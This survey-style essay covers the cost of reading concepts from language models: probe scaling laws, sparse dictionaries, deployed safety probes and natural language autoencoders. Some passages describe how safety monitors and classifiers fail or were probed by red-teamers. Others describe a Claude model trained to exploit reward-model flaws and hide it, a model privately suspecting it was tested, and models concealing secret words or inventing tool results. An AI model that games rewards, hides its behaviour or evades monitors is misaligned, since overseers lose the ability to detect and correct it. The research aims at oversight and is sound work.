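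How much must be read also depends on the concept. LEACE needs one direction for any two-valued concept and needed 17 for 18 parts of speech, while the character count follows a curve through six dimensions. A concept's rarity doesn't affect a probe once the labels exist, but it determines how large a dictionary has to be. Rarity can also make labels hard to collect. Unless someone writes the examples, finding 1,000 of something that occurs once in a billion tokens requires searching a trillion tokens.

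### Finding a concept with labels

Recovering one concept involves finding it, reading it on each input, checking that the reading measures the concept it is labeled with, and repeating all this for the next model. Model size affects the work required for each part differently.

For truth probes on Qwen2.5, Wu and Wei found that it takes about $B/\sqrt{N}$ labels to get halfway from chance to a model's error floor, where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions and $B$ is 3,400. Running the model on one labelled text takes computation roughly proportional to $N$, because each token passes through all the parameters. The total computation is therefore proportional to

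$$N \times \frac{B}{\sqrt{N}} = B\sqrt{N} .$$

A model ten times as large needs about a third as many labels but 3.2 times as much computation. At 7 billion parameters, the formula gives 1,285 labels and 9,000 units of computation, where one unit is a billion parameters processing one text. At 70 billion, it gives 406 labels and 28,400 units.

Whether the total bill rises depends on the price of a label. If a label costs $p$ and a unit of computation costs $q$, the bill is

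$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{N}}\,(p + qN) = B\left(\frac{p}{\sqrt{N}} + q\sqrt{N}\right) ,$$

which falls as the model grows for as long as labelling a text costs more than running the model on it. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 5.6 trillion operations for a 40-token text, a fraction of a second on a modern GPU. With human labels, larger models should therefore be cheaper to probe. With labels that a program generates from Wikidata, only the computation is left, and the bill rises.

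The halfway point is a poor goal in practice, because it means an error of about 0.30 at 7B and 0.28 at 70B. Solving the law for a fixed target error $\varepsilon$ gives

$$D = \frac{B}{\sqrt{N}} \times \frac{0.5 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon - E(N)} ,$$

where $E(N)$ is the floor, about 0.098 at 7B and 0.059 at 70B. As the target approaches the smaller model's floor, the number of labels that model needs shoots up:

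| Target error | Labels, 7B | Labels, 70B | Computation, 7B | Computation, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway to the floor | 1,285 | 406 | 9,000 | 28,400 |
| 0.20 | 3,800 | 860 | 26,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.15 | 8,600 | 1,560 | 60,000 | 109,000 |
| 0.11 | 41,000 | 3,100 | 287,000 | 217,000 |
| 0.09 | Out of reach | 5,400 | – | 375,000 |

For easy targets the smaller model takes less computation, and for hard ones the larger model does.

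The larger model gains an advantage sooner in the measurements than the law predicts. To reach an error of 0.15, the 7B model (7.6 billion parameters) needed 16,000 labels, or 122,000 units of computation, and the 72B model needed 790 labels, or 57,000 units. The larger model therefore took about half the computation, whereas the law predicts it would take nearly twice as much. Even at the halfway point, the two needed almost the same computation, with 16,200 units for the 7B model and 17,700 for the 72B model. The measurements differ from the law because the 7B model does worse than the trend and the 72B model does better. The square root describes the trend across seven sizes, where the fitted slope is −0.51 with a standard error of 0.15, but it doesn't reliably predict the difference between any two models.

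The growth in computation also varies between model families. If the halfway point falls as $N^{-c}$, computation grows as $N^{1-c}$. For CC++, the probe that reads every layer, $c$ ranges from 0.11 in Ministral-3 to 0.64 in Qwen3.5, so a model ten times larger would take 7.8 times as much computation in Ministral-3 and 2.3 times as much in Qwen3.5. For the probe that reads only the last token, $c$ ranges from 0.50 to 1.48. When $c$ is above 1, larger models need less computation as well as fewer labels.

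Wu and Wei used the laws to choose between collecting more labels and moving to the next larger model, comparing the options by the number of parameters times the number of labels. The laws predicted that reducing the error to 0.13 would take 14,900 labels at 7B or 7,230 at 14B, which makes the product slightly lower at 14B. This matched the measurements. Across 45 cases in which one option's product was at least twice the other's, their predictions were right about which was lower 33 times.

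Mixture-of-experts models don't fit the assumption that each label requires using all $N$ parameters. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. With a million labels, a last-token probe on it had an error of 0.044. The trend for ordinary models in its family predicts an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the measured error is closer to the prediction for 35 billion, and a similar Gemma-4 model showed the same pattern. Such a model has much of the readability of a large model but uses only as many parameters per token as a small one.

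The compute needed to search for circuits and for variables scales differently. Attribution scores all neurons together, so with the same number of sentences, the compute for the circuit search in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* should grow roughly in proportion to $N$. To find variables in a 12-layer model, Pîslar and colleagues needed 36 searches for each hypothesis. The same procedure on an 80-layer model would need 240, and each search would also take more compute.

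### Finding a concept without labels

For a dictionary, the rarity of the concept can matter more than the size of the model. A concept that occurs with frequency $p$ needs a dictionary with roughly $1/p$ working latents, according to the rule that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The computation needed to train a dictionary is proportional to the number of latents, the number of training examples and the width of the layer.

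A concept ten times as rare takes 100 times as much training compute if the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of latents, and about 45 times as much if it grows as slowly as it did for GPT-4's dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues' tests also suggest a factor below 100, because as the compute budget increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

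Making the model ten times larger has a milder effect on the dictionary. The width of Qwen2.5 models grows as about $N^{0.44}$, so each latent needs 2.8 times as many weights. Running the model to collect its activations takes ten times as much compute.

| Change | Training the dictionary | Collecting activations |
|---|---|---|
| Concept ten times as rare | 45 to 100 times | 4.5 to 10 times |
| Model ten times as large, same number of latents | 2.8 times | 10 times |

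The bottom row assumes that a concept of a given frequency needs the same number of latents in any model, which is uncertain because the frequency rule comes from a single model. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, but rare concepts hardly affect that error. If a larger model makes more distinctions among common things, those distinctions could take up latents that would otherwise represent a rare concept.

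A trained dictionary still has no labels, and explaining its entries costs more computation. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, published the running times of their method for explaining transcoder features. It traces which earlier tokens made a feature fire and which output tokens the feature then influenced. On one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, the times for Gemma 2-2B were:

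| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Running the model on 24 million tokens and storing activations for all layers, once | 5 |
| Analysing what activates 1,000 features | 8 |
| Tracing the effect of those features on the next 5 tokens | 4 more |
| Tracing it on the next 15 tokens instead | 12 more |

At 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 features, explaining all 426,000 features in a set of 26 dictionaries would take about 3,400 GPU-hours, or 142 days on one GPU. At the same rate, the 12 million working latents in Claude's largest dictionary would take 96,000 GPU-hours, and probably longer because each pass through a larger model takes more compute. These estimates exclude running the language model that writes the descriptions.

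Looking up one concept takes far less work than explaining every latent. Templeton and colleagues examined only the five most active latents for each phrase. For 32 boroughs, that is at most 160 latents, which would take a little over an hour at the Gemma rate.

Some features don't need this analysis. Golimblevskaia and colleagues described 59% of the features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma 2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B from the weights alone, checking each candidate token with one run of the model. The method works for features that respond to particular tokens, but not for those that depend on context.

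### Reading it on each input

A one-layer probe reads a smaller share of the network as models get deeper. If each of $L$ layers outputs $d$ residual-stream activations per token, the probe reads $d$ out of $Ld$, or $1/L$. In Qwen2.5, that is 4.2% for the 24-layer 0.5B model and 1.25% for the 80-layer 72B model. The share depends only on depth, so it rises slightly from the 36-layer 3B model to the 28-layer 7B model.

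The absolute number of activations read still grows, from 896 to 8,192. But the number of parameters grows 148-fold over the same range, so the probe adds proportionally less to the work of running the model. It adds one multiplication for every 550,000 parameters at 0.5B and one for every 9 million at 72B. Even CC++ adds only one for every 111,000 parameters at 72B.

Someone who runs the model only to read the concept still has to compute most of its layers (64 of 80 for truth in the 72B model), and this computation grows with model size.

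### Checking it

The computation needed for checking depends partly on how rare the mistakes are. To have a 95% chance of seeing a false trigger with frequency $p$, a researcher must read about $3/p$ tokens. For a phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens, that means 30 million tokens, whatever the size of the model. Computing the activations for those tokens takes ten times as much computation in a model ten times as large.

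Checks that intervene on the model can require even more computation in larger models, because single units tend to have less effect. When Gurnee and colleagues silenced one French neuron, the effect on the loss was 40 times smaller in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest. If the loss varies equally from text to text in both models, measuring the smaller effect with the same relative precision takes 1,600 times as many texts. Silencing a group of neurons would have a larger effect, but researchers would first have to find the group.

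Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Their features scored poorly on a test of whether changing a feature alters the output as its description predicts, and so did the features from the other methods they tested. They suspect that other parts of the model compensate for the change, and suggest intervening on groups of features or whole circuits instead.

### Starting again with each new model

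Labels can be reused for the next model, but almost everything else has to be redone because neuron numbers, directions and latents are specific to one set of weights. Gurnee and colleagues note that a labelled dataset works for any model unless the labels depend on how the model splits text into tokens. They also warn that larger models may use more specific concepts, which would make old labels too coarse. If 16,000 labels are used for ten models, the labelling work averages 1,600 labels per model, but every probe still has to be trained and checked.

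The laws may need refitting after a model is trained as an assistant. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes on the assistant versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models. With 100,000 labels, the errors were 0.60 to 0.87 times those of the base models. The laws fitted to the base models overestimated the error for every combination of model size and label count, by 0.084 on average, which is a lot for a forecast.

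### How far the measurements reach

For truth probes, 70 billion parameters is just inside the measured range, which ends at 73 billion. Wu and Wei also tested longer extrapolations, using the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models to predict errors at 32B and 72B. With the largest number of labels, 68% of the laws' predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 23% when they assumed the same error as at 3B. Over whole learning curves, only 39% of the laws' predictions were that close.

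A trillion-parameter model is 14 times as large as the biggest one measured, so the jump is of a similar size. Under the law for Qwen2.5, it would have a floor of 0.033 and a halfway point of about 110 labels. I treat these as rough guesses because such a model may use a mixture of experts and will usually have had assistant training.

The other trends have less evidence behind them. Gurnee and colleagues counted neurons only in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the 200-neuron circuit comes from an 8-billion-parameter model. The dictionaries behind the frequency rule had at most about 12 million working latents, so applying the rule to one with a billion means extrapolating by a factor of more than 80.

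### Planning ahead

We also can't use small models to measure how much of a network must be read to recover a concept that those models don't have or don't use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied whether models prepare for a word before writing it in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count this as planning only if an internal representation of the future word causes the model to write that word and also affects the words before it. For example, a model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" first if it is going to write "accountant".

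The study used transcoders to test five Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always produced "a". The 4B and 8B models produced "an" in some of the cases that called for it, and the 14B model did in more than 80% of them. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all the failures. In a related task, models below 14B could compute that one dog was left but still produced "there are 1 dog".

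In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote the article. Setting these planning features to zero made "an" less likely when the model had chosen it correctly, and multiplying them by five made it more likely when the model had failed. Multiplying them also helped the 4B and 8B models, so these models seem to have an early form of the mechanism. They had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded. Models smaller than 4B seldom had any active.

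The features represent the word in general, whether or not the model is planning. A probe for "accountant" might therefore work in a small model that never uses the word to choose between "a" and "an". Larger models do use the representation this way. Testing whether the features control the output would detect that change, while testing only whether the word can be decoded could miss it. The evidence comes from one model family and from planning over short distances. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often represented a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones didn't use it to choose the words leading up to it.

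## What the cost means for oversight

Reading one known concept now takes little enough computation to do on live traffic. Google has put probes for harmful requests into Gemini, and Anthropic has run them on real conversations with Claude. False alarms and concepts that nobody has thought to look for are now bigger problems than computation.

### Probes on deployed models

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that screened conversations for help with weapons. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, they added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried reusing the guarded model's own activations instead. They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked about biological weapons.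 One detector was a linear probe that scored every token, smoothed the scores along the text and kept the highest. It did about as well as a separate classifier with 2% of the model's computation, while adding roughly 0.1%. Another retrained only the model's last layer. It added about 4% and matched a separate classifier that added 25%. (The added costs are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential.)

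*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines a probe with a separate classifier. Wu and Wei's CC++ probe is based on this probe. In a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the conversation, and the final decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores.

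For a month from December 1, 2025, the team ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, alongside the live service. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Blocking everything the probe passed on would have produced about 110 times as many refusals. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get around the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked on all eight test questions. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%.

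Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for the original classifiers, but the probe explains little of that difference. Their own version of the older system refused 0.073%, and two systems that used more computation and had no probes refused slightly less than 0.05%. The probe mainly saved computation and made the system harder to get around.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. The design the researchers selected passes each token's activations through a small neural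 network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3%, although they had trained it on short prompts, and training on long prompts would have cost 22 times as much.

They compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to judge each request:

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
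| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Overall, weighted towards ordinary false alarms | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The probe did slightly worse than Gemini overall but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

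Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% is high when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million short prompts are attacks, the probe catches about 91 and raises about 7,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 78 is real. This is why both companies use a second stage.

Many false alarms come from technical vocabulary. A biologist's harmless question may contain the same words as a dangerous one, and a probe that judges a conversation by its highest-scoring passage can react to a single term. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) changed the training so that the probe needs evidence from several passages. They average the scores within windows of 16 tokens, then judge the conversation by the mean of its eight highest windows. If the highest window scores 6 and the next seven highest each score −2, the maximum is 6 but the mean is −1, which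 counts as harmless. They also penalize uneven scores in harmless conversations.

At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught about 36% more harmful ones than the strongest earlier probes of this type. On Llama 3.1 8B, it has 262,000 weights, while a fine-tuned classifier adds about 90 million. The probe matched the classifier on biology, beat it on chemistry and lost to it on a more general set of high-stakes conversations. Probes that read the residual stream, as most do, consistently did worse than those that read the outputs of the attention or MLP parts. The researchers acknowledge that long expert discussions still cause errors.

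*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and with similar framing. A probe on a Llama model, with its threshold set on ordinary test data, blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a related problem in probes that detect instructions hidden in data an AI agent reads.

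### One concept, a thousand, or one without a name

Watching for one named concept is a different task from covering a long list, and noticing a concept that nobody has named is different again. The table gives the computation for one layer of Qwen3.5-27B, which has 5,120 activations per token:

| Task | Tool | Multiplications per token | Compared with running the model | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
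| One named concept | One probe | 5,120 | 0.00002% | Labels for one concept |
| 1,000 named concepts | 1,000 probes | 5.1 million | 0.02% | Labels for 1,000 concepts |
| An unnamed concept, once in 80,000 tokens | 80,000 latents | 410 million | 1.5% | Training the dictionary, explaining 80,000 latents |
| An unnamed concept, once in a billion tokens | A billion latents | 5.1 trillion | 190 times | Training about 10 trillion parameters |

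The last two rows assume that the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet holds for Qwen.

For the list of 1,000 concepts, computation is hardly an issue, but labelling is more of one. If each concept needs 3,000 labels, as sycophancy did in a 7-billion-parameter model, the list needs 3 million. At ten seconds per label, that is about 8,300 hours of work. AI models can do much of it, as Claude did when it wrote both halves of each pair for Wu and Wei's general-harm task, but then any blind spots in the labelling model carry over to all the probes.

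False alarms also accumulate. If each of 1,000 probes independently flags 0.1% of harmless texts, 63% of harmless texts will set off at least one probe. To keep the total near 0.1%, each probe can flag only one harmless text in a million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 million harmless texts with no false alarms. Probes for related concepts tend to flag the same texts, which lowers the total somewhat, but a long list of probes still needs much stricter thresholds than a single probe and so misses more of the texts it should flag.

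An unnamed concept has no labels to train a probe on. A dictionary may contain candidates, but someone still has to notice that one of them matters.

### Dictionaries for discovery

SAEs have a mixed reputation, partly because people judge them both on handling known concepts and on discovering unknown ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results concern known concepts. In those tests, researchers choose a concept in advance, then try to detect it, such as a mention of basketball in a text, or steer the model with it, such as by making the model more flattering. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes detected such concepts at least as well as SAEs did. Wu and colleagues found the same for 500 other concepts, and that prompting or fine-tuning steered a model better than an SAE did. Google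 DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after results like these.

Peng and colleagues think there are good reasons for these failures. An SAE's latents are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do. As for steering, companies already train their models to follow instructions, so asking for a concept works well.

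The positive results come from tasks where the concept is the output. Researchers have used SAEs to find which properties of a headline predict clicks, and which concepts a model represents when it finishes the first line of a poem. "Unknown" here only means that the researcher didn't know in advance which concept was the answer. Surprise is a familiar idea, but someone studying headlines may not know that it predicts clicks. A probe can't produce a list of candidate concepts as an SAE can.

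This argument explains the published results well, but discovery has its own failures. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a discovery task with a known answer, in which AI agents had to find the root cause of a model's odd behaviour. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed flaw was that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate.

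Giving the agents an SAE didn't reliably help. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for flaws in reward models, and its training text lacked the documents that taught the model about those flaws. In an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded when the SAE's training text included those documents. So an SAE can reveal a concept the researcher hasn't thought of, but probably only if the concept appears often enough in the SAE's training text. Absorption can also leave gaps in the features an SAE does have.

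### The direct translator

Probes have another weakness that more labels can't fix, because people can only label what they can judge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The AI may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the video would label it as present.

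Suppose we train a reader on the AI's activations to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?", using human answers as labels. At least two readers would fit the labels. A *direct translator* puts into words what the activations encode about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They agree when the person is right and differ when the person is wrong, which is when we need the reader.

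Training can favour the simulator for two reasons. If the camera fooled people in 50 of 10,000 training cases, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator only 9,950. If people made no mistakes, the two tie, and the outcome may depend on which is simpler. A simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions, which stays about the same size however capable the AI becomes. A translator has to convert the AI's concepts into ours, which could get more complicated as the AI grows and its concepts move further from ours.

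Wu and Wei found that truth probes get better and need fewer labels as models grow, up to 72 billion parameters, the opposite of what one would expect on a naive reading. A linear probe on the 72B model also has only 8,192 weights, far too few to simulate a person.

Neither point settles the matter. A model trained on human writing probably already represents what people would say, and a linear probe could read that without doing the simulating itself. Wu and Wei's data also fit both readings. The labels come from Wikidata, so the true answer and the answer of a well-informed person are almost always the same, and we would expect the error to fall under either reading. The growth in complexity may also begin only when models have concepts that people lack.

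The probes did much worse on Cooney's models with hidden beliefs, which are a closer test, than on models prompted to lie. This supports the general worry about labels, but it doesn't show that the probes were simulating people, since they could have learned something else that fit the labels. A better test would train probes on labels with known, systematic human mistakes, in a model that has learned the right answers, and check whether the probes repeat the mistakes.

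Two replies also limit how far the argument reaches. First, Christiano, Cotra and Xu deliberately reason about the worst case. They reject a training method if they can imagine any plausible way for it to fail, even if they don't predict that it will. Second, the problem hardly arises for many of today's monitors. Whether a request breaks a company's rules on weapons depends largely on what informed people would decide, so the goal is to predict their judgment. The problem is serious for facts that people can't check, such as whether a long program written by an AI contains a hidden flaw.

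### Networks that are easier to read

Training a network differently can also reduce how much of it must be read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept until about one in 1,000 weights remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one computation across many neurons.

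The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well overall.

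The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Anyone can tell which kind of quotation mark the model is tracking by reading the second neuron alone.

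A circuit this small also lets researchers predict when a model will fail. In another task, the model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The team predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues call their sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run. Training still computes a gradient for every weight, including the 999 in 1,000 that end up as zero. The researchers think these models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models, and they haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They chose three circuits that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day to understand.

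Their more hopeful idea is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. The sparse model could then help explain the ordinary one, but the results are preliminary.

### Describing activations in words

The tool that did help the agents in the reward-model test was a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. Nobody has to label what the activations mean, and the verbalizer can use all of English instead of a fixed dictionary.

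Without initial training, the verbalizer's descriptions were nonsense. The team therefore first trained it on summaries, generated by Claude Opus 4.5 from the text alone, of what a language model might be representing internally. Those summaries explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

Agents with an NLA could find the root cause of the Haiku model's behaviour without access to its training data. The NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned known biases of reward models explicitly, although its training text never did. The verbalizer was a copy of the Haiku model, so it had the relevant knowledge from the start.

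Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions showed this suspicion in more than 5% of the transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never expressed it. The rate rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. They treat these rates as useful for comparisons, not as a measure of how strongly the model believes anything.

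Other groups have also had encouraging results. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word for most of the models by describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions reveal things that a model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is about this kind of knowledge, though here the right answers were known. The advantage may not last as models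 improve, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

#### What the descriptions get wrong

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text that the model had processed. For a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description contained three real names, all wrong.

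The same descriptions were still informative. A language model given only the description answered questions about the text's topic, sentiment, grammar and so on with 79% to 86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more often true. A correct claim about the model's private reasoning would count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it, so the error rate may overstate how often the descriptions are wrong.

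More training doesn't solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about level, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved in all three models they trained. They trace part of the trouble to the reward. If the activations have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach from a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\| ,$$

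where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that would produce $z$. Suppose activations point right, left, up or down equally often. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left average to zero. The error therefore stays at 2, and a true and useful description earns nothing. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. "Horizontal" then helps, because it rules out up and down as explanations of the noisy copy. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

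Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, are more sceptical and think reconstruction is the wrong test altogether. A sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They therefore think NLAs bring back the problem they were meant to solve, because people again have to trust an unverified account. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) responds to a similar concern by judging each claim in a description separately.

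*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, after the first 100 rounds of training, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a maths answer, even though reconstruction kept improving.

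The verbalizer can also fail in a way similar to the human simulator. It is first trained to produce what another model would infer from the text, and it is a full language model that can make its own inferences. A plausible description might therefore reflect the verbalizer's inference about the situation rather than anything in the activation. A linear probe is much less able to make such inferences.

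#### What the descriptions cost

For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, which is modest compared with training a very large dictionary. Using the NLA is the computationally demanding part. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts.

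Bazzani and Mossing reduce this by averaging the activations over a window and describing the average. With windows of 256 tokens, the verbalizer writes about two tokens for each one it covers. Whether this works depends on the concept. In one test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible and Qwen invented the result. Signs of this ran through the whole invented passage, so wider windows picked them up more often, until the windows extended beyond the passage. A secret word showed up mostly at the start of the model's answer, so averaging diluted it.

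They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens, and finished with a short round of training that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. Applying that reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. None of the changes helped much to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, perhaps because activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

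Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model replied, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.
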